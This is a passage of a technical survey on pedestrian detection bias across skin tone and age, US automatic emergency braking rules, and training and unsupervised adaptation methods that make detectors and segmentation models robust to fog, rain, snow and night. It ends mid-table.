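Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared detection of pedestrians with light and dark skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to predict how easily skin burns, and classed types 1 to 3 as light and 4 to 6 as dark. Three online workers judged each cropped pedestrian from the BDD100K training images. The researchers accepted a label if two workers agreed, and labelled the validation images themselves.

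In a first trial, even the same annotator labelled the same small crop differently at different times, so Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, for example 65 pixels wide and 155 tall. This left 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people in the validation images. The audit therefore covers people close to the car, who are the easiest to detect. Farther away, hardly any pixels show skin, so clothing probably matters more.

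Eight versions of Faster R-CNN and the related Mask R-CNN, all trained on COCO, had an average AP of 67.1 for light-skinned and 55.9 for dark-skinned pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less precise boxes around dark-skinned people. An imprecise box can distort the estimated distance, but it is much less dangerous than failing to detect the pedestrian.

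Some of the imprecision may come from the labels, because BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase and COCO's generally don't. If one group carried more luggage in these images, the boxes for that group would fit worse. The gap was in fact smaller for a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K (6.3 points) than for the same model trained on COCO (9.5 points).

The gap was 12.5 points among fully visible people, so occlusion did not explain it. The gap reversed at night, but only 15 of the night-time pedestrians had dark skin. Giving dark-skinned people three times the weight in training raised the score for both groups and narrowed the gap slightly, to 5.1 points.

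The main objection to this audit is its small sample, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that the AP for the dark-skinned group could be off by 17 points and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. They deliberately used a cautious formula; treating AP as a simple percentage gives a margin of error of about 11 points for the difference between the groups, roughly the size of the gap the audit found.

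They reply that the gap persisted across models, training settings and the larger training set. But all eight models were tested on the same 100 dark-skinned people, who could still have happened to be difficult to detect. The training set includes 789 dark-skinned people, so it provides better evidence, at least for detectors that were not trained on it.

### A finding that disappeared

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger audit of eight detectors, four general-purpose and four designed for pedestrians. Their 8,311 images came from BDD100K and two European datasets, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. They labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children, and 8,805 as male and 7,265 as female. All were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. For skin tone, they used the 3,513 existing labels from the BDD100K training images, so any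 errors in those labels affect both audits.

The paper has appeared in several versions. The first, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the revised results, detectors miss light-skinned pedestrians more often, by 0.44 points. The table shows both sets of miss rates in percent. The revised rates are calculated from the paper's results for three levels of image contrast, and they reproduce the 0.44-point gap.

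| Detector | Light skin, first version | Dark skin, first version | Light skin, revised | Dark skin, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1 | 38.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 10.8 | 38.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 42.6 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 61.4 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 52.9 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
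| PRNet | 59.7 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

YOLOX and RetinaNet caused almost all of the original gap, which was 0.2 points without them. Each missed about 306 of the 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version but only 30 and 35 in the revised one. The figures for the four pedestrian detectors are identical in both versions, so Li and colleagues must have rerun or rescored only the general-purpose detectors. An error in the first evaluation seems the most likely reason, but the revised paper doesn't explain the change. In its introduction, Li and colleagues write that the detectors show significant bias across skin tone groups, just before they report a gap of only 0.44 points.

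The original claim had spread by then. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the reported bias as an incident because of the potential harm to pedestrians. The revised results do not support the original claim. Only Wilson and colleagues' finding about imprecise boxes remains, and it is uncertain.

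### Children

The age gap in miss rates was 19.67 percentage points in the first version and is 20.14 in the revision. Every detector misses children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, for example, misses about 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children. With 591 children, chance could shift a detector's miss rate for them by about 4 points, far less than the gap.

To check whether the imbalance between adults and children affected the result, Li and colleagues repeated the test with only 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the adults. The gap stayed at 20 to 21 points, which is unsurprising because removing adults at random doesn't change the share that a detector misses. The check can't show whether detectors would do better if trained on more children.

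Li and colleagues think detectors probably miss children more often than adults because children are smaller in the image, and they show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres appears about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. Missing a child is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. A stricter test would compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap vanished, a camera with higher resolution would help, and if it remained, the detector would need more children in its training data.

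Gender made little difference to detection overall, with a gap of 1.19 points. Two annotators labelled age and gender independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement was high, but they could still be wrong in the same way, since both may judge by the same cues, such as hair or clothes.

### Night and rain

Li and colleagues report that the age gap, averaged across detectors, grows from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 at night. The four pedestrian detectors differ from this average. In the first version of the paper, they miss an average of 29 percent of adults and 49 percent of children by day, and 63 and 80 percent at night. Their gap therefore shrinks slightly, from 20 points to 17. However, the share of children they detect falls proportionally more, from 51 to 20 percent, compared with a fall from 71 to 37 percent for adults. Whether darkness affects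 the detection of children more than that of adults thus depends on whether one compares absolute or relative changes. The night figures also rest on only about 70 children, almost all from EuroCity Persons.

In rain, three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer have a statistically significant age gap. The small sample explains this better than Li and colleagues' suggestion that rain may slightly reduce bias. The average gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). All the miss rates for children in rain are multiples of 5 percent, which implies that there were only 20 children, and a gap of 16 points can easily fail a significance test with so few.

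Rain raised the miss rate for every group of pedestrians. Skin tone labels exist only for BDD100K, so the skin tone results compare wet and dry scenes within that dataset. In rain, the average miss rate rose from 25 to 46 percent for light-skinned pedestrians and from 26 to 45 percent for dark-skinned ones. The miss rate of Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors in the audit, rose from 4.6 to 15.3 percent for light-skinned pedestrians. The datasets had too few images of fog and snow to test either, and Li and colleagues point out that fog would also hide the features annotators need to judge age and skin tone.

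### More recent audits

Newer studies examine more of the conditions that can create a detection gap. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) deals with confounding factors in bad weather. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) divides pedestrians by pose and by how much of them is hidden, which helps because a difference in posture or occlusion can look like a difference between groups of people.

The supply of skin-tone labels has hardly improved since 2019. *InsightBoard* (2026), a tool for monitoring group differences while a model trains, uses BDD100K labels in which skin tone is unknown for 6,614 people, light for 2,883 and dark for 847. Wilson and colleagues had 889 dark-skinned people across their training and validation sets in 2019. For age, *InsightBoard* lists 6,293 adults, exactly as many as Li and colleagues counted in BDD100K, but it lists 3,051 "young" people while Li and colleagues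 counted 190 children, so the two categories are very unlikely to mean the same thing.

### From open models to cars

The newest of the eight detectors in Li and colleagues' audit, YOLOX, dates from 2021, and no carmaker has confirmed using any of them. Carmakers don't publish details of their software, but it is typically based on the same open-source systems, according to an article in The Next Web (2023). In the article, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, is therefore confident that carmakers' software has the same problems.

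That argument is plausible for children, who are small in any camera's image. The detectors in the audit miss between 26 and 61 percent of the children, but the argument doesn't justify applying those percentages to a particular car, because a carmaker trains on its own data, combines several frames and often adds radar.

Track tests measure how the whole system performs, including the brakes, but they use dummies instead of people. They can compare an adult dummy with a child dummy, or dark clothing with light, but they can't cover the variety of people in 8,311 street images. AAA's test with sprayed water, in which one of three cars failed, used a dummy car, so it gives no direct evidence about pedestrians in rain.

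David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, said in Carrier Management (2024) that the institute's research had shown that existing pedestrian braking systems "weren't performing well in the dark". AAA tested four cars in 2019 and also found their pedestrian braking ineffective at night.

Clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians doesn't necessarily help these systems. In later IIHS tests in the dark, two of three cars hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes did not solve the problem. This may be because a camera exposed for a dark road records the strips as a few bright lines that don't resemble a person.

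IIHS compared real-world crash records for cars with and without pedestrian braking. Equipped cars had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes, but there was no clear benefit on dark roads without street lighting. This agrees with the track tests. The reason is unclear because crash reports seldom record whether the camera missed the pedestrian or the car braked too late. People who buy equipped cars may also drive differently.

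### The US braking rule

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In the darkness tests, the car approaches a dummy on an unlit track and must stop without touching it. Some runs use low beams and others use high beams. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

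NHTSA made small changes to the rule in November 2024, including a correction to the test with a partly hidden pedestrian (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's reason is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in its preliminary tests. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that carmakers may be unable to certify their vehicles in time and so be barred from selling them. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency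 Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The test results can support either side because they show that the standard is hard to meet and that today's cars leave pedestrians at risk in the dark.

The extension of the automatic emergency braking deadline is only a proposal, as Jacob notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, though some trade publications, including Land Line, describe it as already decided. The 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA completes the change. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a braking system detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

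## Training detectors and segmentation models to withstand corruption

If detectors fail in noise or snow partly because they were trained on clean images, different training should help. Researchers test this by changing the training while keeping the model and test images the same. A model that trains on noisy images and scores better on noisy images may have learned to handle only that noise. Better scores on corruptions it never trained on are stronger evidence, but a carmaker needs better scores in real fog, rain and snow.

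### Repainting the training images

Networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture, which noise and bad weather can destroy while a car's outline remains visible. Michaelis and colleagues tried to weaken this reliance with style transfer, replacing the texture of each training photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting. A car may end up covered in brushstrokes, but it stays in the same place, so its original bounding box can be reused.

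They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the repainted copies alone, or on both.

| Training images | PASCAL, clean | PASCAL, corrupted | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Repainted | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

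Training on the copies instead of the original images lowers the score on clean images by 8 to 15 points, and on COCO it also lowers the score on corrupted images. Adding the copies to the originals lowers the clean score by at most 1.7 points and raises the corrupted score on all three datasets. Using both sets doubles the number of training images, but longer training probably doesn't explain the gain on corrupted images, since the clean score did not rise.

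The detector was not deliberately trained on the 15 test corruptions. However, when Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) applied style transfer to Cityscapes in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, the resulting images were visibly noisy, so some of the improvement may come from accidental training on noise.

### Training on noise and other corruptions

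Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned an image classifier on images with added Gaussian noise and blur. Its average error on 15 corruptions fell from 40.9 to 32.5 percent, but its error on clean images rose from 11.8 to 13.2 percent. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and several others resemble it, so much of this gain is on corruptions that are the same as or similar to those used in training.

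Training on noise and blur makes a network rely less on fine detail. Saikia and colleagues found that the more they reduced a model's reliance on fine detail, the worse it did on clean images and on corruptions such as fog, which mainly affect coarse contrast. Training with random contrast changes improved performance on fog, frost and brightness changes without reducing it on clean images, but worsened performance on blur.

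*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes a similar pattern across many studies, where models stay accurate on the corruptions they trained on but get worse on others. *SimROD* (2021) cites evidence that a model's error on a corruption depends strongly on how much the corruption looks like the changes used in training. BEVFormer also improved far more in artificial snow than with lost cameras when Xie and colleagues trained it on their own test corruptions.

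### Mixed augmentation and the problem of boxes

Augmentation means altering training images to make them more varied. AugMix, a method from image classification, applies several random chains of operations, such as rotating, shearing and reducing the number of brightness levels, and blends the results with the original image $x$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i} w_i\,T_i(x)$$

Here $T_i$ is a chain of operations, the weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is the original image's share of the mix, also random. Training also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for $x$ and $x_{\text{mix}}$.

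Shifting or rotating an image of a car does not change its classification label, but it does change where a detector should place the box. If an operation shifts the image sideways by 10 pixels and the box does not move, a car 200 pixels wide still overlaps its box with an IoU of 0.90. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide, the IoU drops to 0.33, and the detector learns to draw the box in the wrong place. Moving the box too would solve this for one shift, but AugMix blends several differently shifted copies, and no single box fits them all. Segmentation has the same problem at every pixel. Colour changes can also erase a faint pedestrian whose label remains.

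*Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea as OA-Mix, which divides the image into objects, background and random boxes and alters each region separately. It shifts and rotates each object within its own region, so the object stays inside its bounding box. For objects that don't stand out much, it keeps a larger share of the original pixels. The table shows AP on Cityscapes-C.

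| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 15.4 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 29.8 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 18.1 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 5.0 |
| Repainted images | 36.3 | 17.2 | 4.8 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 37.3 | 5.2 |

AugMix reduces performance on clean images by as much as it improves performance on corrupted ones, while OA-Mix avoids this reduction. An additional training objective raised the average score under corruption to 21.8.

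The comparison with repainting is probably unfair. The low clean score suggests that Lee and colleagues replaced the original images with repainted ones, which Michaelis and colleagues had already found to work less well than using both. Adding repainted copies raised the earlier Faster R-CNN's score on Cityscapes-C by 5.0 points, close to the 5.4-point gain from OA-Mix, although the two baselines differ. Neither method comes close to solving noise or snow. Even with OA-Mix, the detector loses more than 80 percent of its clean score under each.

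### Painting classes in random colours

The method by Kamann and colleagues makes use of the pixel labels that segmentation already needs. Their program takes the label map of a training image, gives every class a random flat colour and blends the result with the photograph:

$$I_{\text{blend}} = \alpha\,I_{\text{painted}} + (1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{photo}}$$

The program picks a random $\alpha$ between a minimum of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the network, and a maximum of 0.99. This leaves little of the original texture, so the network has to learn more from shapes. The program alters half the images in each training step, which adds only about 2.5 percent to the training time.

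Both the random colours and the blending matter. Painting each class in its average real colour did not improve robustness, because the network learned which colour belongs to which class. Fully painted images ($\alpha = 1$) did not help either, and the researchers suspect that the network learns photographs and painted images as two separate tasks.

The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ with the Xception-41 backbone on Cityscapes.

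| Test images | Standard training | Painted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.9 | 46.9 |
| Brightness | 63.6 | 73.4 |
| Fog | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| Snow | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Defocus blur | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| JPEG compression | 38.5 | 15.7 |

Blur smears outlines and strong JPEG compression adds false ones, so a network that relies on shape gains little or gets worse. Kamann and colleagues describe most of the losses as marginal, but the JPEG score fell with all five backbones they tested, by 2 to 23 points. The noise results also need some caution because, although the networks never trained on noise, the researchers chose the range of $\alpha$ by testing on Gaussian noise.

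Another experiment tested whether the networks use shape. With every car replaced by a flat patch of one colour, a standard network labelled 25 percent of the car pixels correctly and the painted-class network 79 percent. For buildings, which have no typical outline, the painted-class network did worse than the standard one (51 against 89 percent). The tests used only Cityscapes and artificially corrupted versions of it, so they don't show whether the method helps in real weather.

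### Retraining LiDAR detectors

Han and colleagues trained two LiDAR detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. The six corruptions were missing points, extra points, shifted points, random clutter, rain and snow. Seven already trained detectors, including standard versions of these two, first processed each scan with and without its corruption, and a program calculated how much their combined output changed:

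$$u = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \Delta_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{miss}}$$

The three terms measure changes in confidence, changes in box position and shape, and the share of boxes without a counterpart in the other scan. Training then went from the scans with the lowest $u$ to those with the highest. The researchers also shrank both detectors to make them faster.

The table gives AP for cars on corrupted scans from the driving datasets KITTI and ONCE. "Plain retraining" refers to the full-size detector trained on the same mixture of scans.

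| Detector and dataset | Original | Plain retraining | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, KITTI | 61.03 | 64.73 | 64.35 |
| SECOND, KITTI | 62.17 | 67.84 | 67.10 |
| PointRCNN, ONCE | 25.02 | 32.20 | 32.20 |
| SECOND, ONCE | 35.92 | 46.32 | 46.72 |

Plain retraining gives nearly the same robustness as the full method, so the method's main benefit is a smaller and faster detector. PointRCNN needs less than half as much memory. The training order seems to help, since it raised the full-size PointRCNN's score on corrupted KITTI scans from 64.86 to 67.12, but shrinking the detector lowers the score by about the same amount.

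The gains from training shrink with distance. On ONCE, PointRCNN's AP for cars under corruption rose by 15 points within 30 metres, by 6.6 points between 30 and 50 metres, and by 0.02 points beyond 50 metres. Han and colleagues note that training can't restore missing measurements. But SECOND gained 4.6 points beyond 50 metres, so PointRCNN's design may also limit its gain at that range.

Pedestrian detection benefits less than car detection. On KITTI, SECOND's AP for pedestrians rose by 0.8 points under corruption but fell from 51.2 to 45.0 on clean scans, a net loss for a vehicle that drives mostly in clear weather. On ONCE, PointRCNN's AP for pedestrians fell on both clean and corrupted scans, although it was already below 5.

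All of these tests use only the six corruptions from training, at the same severity level, and none uses real bad weather. The results therefore show only that a detector can learn to handle corruptions it was trained on. Hahner and colleagues did test in real fog, and found that training on physically simulated fog recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

### Restoring the image first

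A program can try to remove fog or rain from the image before detection, leaving the detector unchanged. Michaelis and colleagues cite studies in which removing rain raised recognition rates, but point out that each such program handles only one kind of distortion. Two of the studies also used traffic surveillance cameras, whose background stays the same from frame to frame, unlike the view from a moving car.

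The fog equation shows how much restoration can achieve. Solving it for an object's clear-weather brightness gives

$$R = \frac{I - L(1-t)}{t}$$

At 100 metres in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, $t$ is about 0.14. Restoration divides by $t$, which makes both the contrast between a car and its background and the camera noise seven times as strong, so the car is no easier to tell from the noise, as with brightening a night image. Restoration can still help a detector trained only on clear images by making the foggy image look more like them, but training on foggy images might achieve the same without an extra program in the car.

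Restoration can also make detection worse. Saikia and colleagues warn that removing noise also removes useful detail and can create new artefacts. In night-time tests by Tan and colleagues, enhancing the images made six of ten segmentation models worse. The limited evidence for daytime driving doesn't justify relying on restoration.

### Gains in real weather

Adding repainted copies of the training images helped Faster R-CNN only a little on real images from BDD100K. It recovered 14 percent of the performance lost in snow and 12 percent of that lost at night, compared with 42 percent in the densest simulated fog that Michaelis and colleagues tested. Rain caused almost no loss, so there was little to recover.

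Saikia and colleagues tested on harsher weather, using DAWN, a collection of 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They trained the backbone as a classifier on cropped pictures of single objects, which avoids the problem with boxes, and then built it into Faster R-CNN. They trained one backbone with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a network with randomly altered weights. The last row of the table gives results for a combination of two detectors, one specialized in noise and blur and the other in contrast changes.

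| Backbone training | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog | Rain | Sand | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.3 | 21.5 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 32.4 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| Two specialized detectors | 32.6 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 33.4 |

AugMix and DeepAugment together pass the test in fog, sand and snow, with gains of about 3 points. The gain in rain is no larger than the gain on clear images, so it probably comes from a better backbone overall. The snow result in the last row is hard to interpret because it is higher than the same pair's score in clear weather, and no other condition improved nearly as much. The pair also takes about twice as much computation.

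Lee and colleagues report that their full method, trained only on sunny daytime images, outperformed earlier ones on a benchmark of night, rain and fog scenes. Some of the fog images are simulated.

### Large pretrained encoders

Large encoders pretrained on varied images show the biggest gains in real weather. In *FisherTune* (2025), the large version of DINOv2, fine-tuned for segmentation only on Cityscapes, scored 75.2 in rain and 76.8 in snow on ACDC. HRNet, also trained on Cityscapes, scored below 45 in both and reached a similar level only when trained on ACDC's own bad-weather images. On a set of real fog photographs, DINOv2 scored 55.3, compared with 37.8 for an older model trained on simulated fog.

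DINOv2 is also a larger and newer network, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe a better-controlled experiment in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. The winning team fine-tuned two small transformers of the same size on Cityscapes, with the same simple decoder. The one with DINOv2 pretraining scored 66.5, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored 44.9. These scores average results on ACDC's real weather images and on images with synthetic changes such as raindrops and lens flare, so the gain in real weather alone could be larger or smaller.

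The 22-point gap may also overstate what a carmaker would gain. SegFormer-B5, a larger model without DINOv2 pretraining, scored 67.4 in the same competition. The largest DINOv2 models scored about 76 to 78, roughly 10 points higher.

Fine-tuning can also give poor results. *U-SEG* (2026) found that DINOv2 did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 when both were trained on Cityscapes, despite longer training and several attempts at freezing parts of the encoder. On the more varied ADE20K images, even a small DINOv2 model easily beat the ResNet-50. *U-SEG* attributes this to the lack of variety in Cityscapes, but the competition winners succeeded with the same dataset, so training details probably matter too. The large DINOv2 model also has about 304 million parameters, which is a lot for a car's onboard computer.

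## Adapting to fog, night and snow without new labels

A carmaker can record thousands of hours of snowy driving cheaply, but labelling the recordings is expensive. Annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each ACDC image, or about 5,300 hours on the 1,600 training images. Unsupervised domain adaptation aims to avoid this work by training a model for bad weather on labelled images from clear weather and unlabelled images from bad weather.

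Training on even a few labelled images is hard to outperform with adaptation methods that use no new labels. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods on ACDC, all with the same DeepLabv2 network, and the best reached an mIoU of 45.7. The network scored 38.0 when trained only on Cityscapes, 47.1 when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images and 55.3 when trained on all 1,600.

### Aligning features

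Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN (2018) applied adversarial feature alignment to object detection. It adds two small classifiers to a detector, one for the features of the whole image and one for the features of each candidate object. The classifiers learn to tell clear images from foggy ones. The detector learns to find the labelled objects in the clear images and also to produce features that the classifiers can't tell apart:

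$$\min_{F}\max_{D}\;\bigl[L_{\text{det}}(F)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(F,D)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the detector, $D$ the classifiers, $L_{\text{det}}$ the detection error on clear images, $L_{\text{dom}}$ the classifiers' error and $\lambda$ a weight. If the features no longer reveal the fog, the part of the detector that draws the boxes should work about as well on foggy images as on clear ones.

However, the features only have to match overall, so a foggy road could end up with the features of a clear sky without making the classifiers' task any easier. Four of the eight methods tested on ACDC rely mainly on adversarial alignment. They scored between 32.7 and 39.0, and three of them made the model worse. ADVENT, for example, lowered the IoU for sky from 44.2 to 18.3. Sakaridis and colleagues used each method's default settings, which its developers had chosen for adapting models from computer-generated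 streets to real ones, so tuning might have helped. The best method, FDA, is simpler. It gives clear images the coarse colours and brightness of bad-weather images and trains the model on them with their true labels.

### One step of self-training

Most later methods use self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled images. DAFormer (2022) uses two copies of a network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies pseudo-labels. Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Parsing All Adverse Scenes*, build on DAFormer and its successor HRDA. One training step works roughly like this:

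1. The teacher labels a snowy image. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ of each pixel is the class with the highest probability.
2. The program calculates $q$, the share of pixels whose highest probability exceeds 0.968.
3. It cuts some classes out of a labelled clear image and pastes them onto the snowy one, along with their true labels.
4. The student trains on the clear image and on the mixed image. Each pseudo-labelled pixel adds $-q\log p_\theta(\hat y)$ to the loss, where $p_\theta$ is the student's probability.
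5. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta$$

Suppose the teacher gives a pixel of snow-covered pavement a probability of 0.6 for road and 0.4 for pavement. The pseudo-label is "road", which discards the teacher's uncertainty. If the weight $q$ is 0.7 and the student gives the same probabilities, the pixel adds about 0.36 to the loss. Training lowers this loss by raising the student's probability for road. After 1,000 steps, the student's weights from those steps make up about 63 percent of the teacher's average, so the teacher has also become more confident that the pavement is road. Once the teacher's confidence exceeds 0.968, the mislabelled pixel also raises $q$, which gives the error more weight.

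Averaging the weights smooths out temporary errors, but not a mistake that the student repeats in every snowy image. *Ultra* (2026) calls this a self-reinforcing hallucination loop. It combines segmentation with image restoration and lets one task influence the other only if a simulated training step suggests a benefit. This check raised its score on ACDC's validation images from 65.4 to 65.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For segmentation, the check also relies on the model's own confidence and pseudo-labels, so a confident error can pass it.

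*ICM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses surfaces that bad weather makes look alike, such as road and pavement. The method divides an image into 64 patches. Where the teacher is uncertain about a patch, the method covers it with pixels from a patch that has the same pseudo-label and about which the teacher is confident. The student must still predict the same class for the covered patch. If the teacher has mistaken snowy pavement for road, the method may paste real road over it and make the label correct, which may be why it helps. The method raised DAFormer's validation score from 62.6 to 64.5, while mixing patches from different classes lowered it to 60.5.

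### Twilight, light fog and a clear view of the same place

A teacher makes fewer mistakes on images that differ only slightly from its training data. GCMA and MGCDA therefore adapt a daytime model to Dark Zurich's twilight images before its night images. On ACDC's night images, GCMA scores 42.9, compared with 29.0 for RefineNet trained only on Cityscapes. GCMA also scores 52.4 in fog, slightly more than CMAda, a method designed for fog. Some of GCMA's gain at night may therefore come from adapting to Swiss streets rather than to darkness.

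CMAda trains on light fog first, then on denser fog. It raised RefineNet's score on Foggy Zurich, a set of real fog photographs, from 34.6 to 46.8. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) also moves from light to dense fog but uses only simulated fog, and reaches 53.5. Li, Gong and colleagues reach 59.9 without ordering the images by density, so good results no longer require a gradual approach.

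Refign pairs each bad-weather image with a clear photograph of the same place. It estimates where each point in the bad-weather image lies in the clear one, shifts the clear image's predicted labels to match and combines them with the teacher's. It gives the shifted labels less weight where the match is uncertain. As in the labelling of ACDC, the clear photograph helps with roads and buildings but not with people and cars. According to *Ultra*, Refign raises DAFormer's score on ACDC from 55.3 to 65.5 and HRDA's from 68.0 to 72.1. A taxi fleet that drives the same streets every day can easily collect the clear photographs.

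### Progress on ACDC

The table shows results on ACDC's test images for methods that adapt from Cityscapes without ACDC training labels.

| Year | Method | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No adaptation (DeepLabv2) | 38.0 |
| 2021 | FDA | 45.7 |
| 2022 | DAFormer | 55.4 |
| 2022 | HRDA | 68.0 |
| 2023 | MIC | 70.4 |
| 2024 | CoDA | 72.6 |
| 2025 | WA²Net | 73.8 |
| 2026 | ICM | 75.7 |

Leta and colleagues list 75.0 for HRNet, 77.3 for Mask2Former and 78.4 for ViT-Adapter, all trained on ACDC's labels. The remaining gap is probably larger than these scores suggest (less than 3 points), because ICM uses DINOv3, a newer pretrained encoder that would also benefit from labels.

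Better networks account for much of the progress in the table. Without the patch mixing, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues scores 1.3 to 2 points lower, so most of its 5-point lead over MIC comes from the encoder. The model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scores 61.9 on ACDC before adaptation, higher than DAFormer's score after adaptation. Training on unlabelled ACDC images raises its score to 66.1, still far below its 81.9 on Cityscapes. *Rein++*, which never trained on ACDC, averages about 76 over the four conditions. That figure may not be comparable with those in the table, but it suggests that a strong pretrained encoder can achieve as much as adaptation.

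The average also hides differences between classes. ICM scores higher than the label-trained HRNet on people (77.2 against 75.5) and riders (60.4 against 54.0), but lower on road (90.2 against 95.3) and much lower on sky (77.4 against 96.1). Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that their method works less well on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart.

These methods still use some labels. Li, Liu and colleagues chose their settings using ACDC's 406 labelled validation images, which took about 1,300 hours to label. A carmaker without labelled bad-weather images would not know whether adaptation had improved or worsened its model.

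On Dark Zurich, scores rose from 42.0 for GCMA to 48.5 for DAFormer, 55.9 for HRDA and 60.2 for both MIC and the method by Li, Gong and colleagues. The scores depend heavily on which images researchers use. *Ultra* reports only 42.1 for HRDA on the 50 validation images.

Detection still needs much more improvement. In *Ultra*'s test of adaptation from clear BDD100K images to ACDC, the detector 2PCNet has an mAP of 16.6 on its own and 18.9 with *Ultra*'s additions.

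### Labels from a larger model

A separate, larger model can also supply the labels. Its errors don't grow during training, because it doesn't learn from the student. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) uses SAM3, a version of the Segment Anything Model that finds whatever a text prompt names. SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, but it can label recordings afterwards.

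The researchers took 156,345 frames from drives with five cameras in fog, rain, snow, direct sun, low light and darkness. They labelled 750 of these frames by hand for testing, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and condition, with 3,169 boxes in all. They trained YOLOv8 further on other frames, which SAM3 had labelled. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | All adverse conditions | Motorway in fog | Residential street in direct sun |
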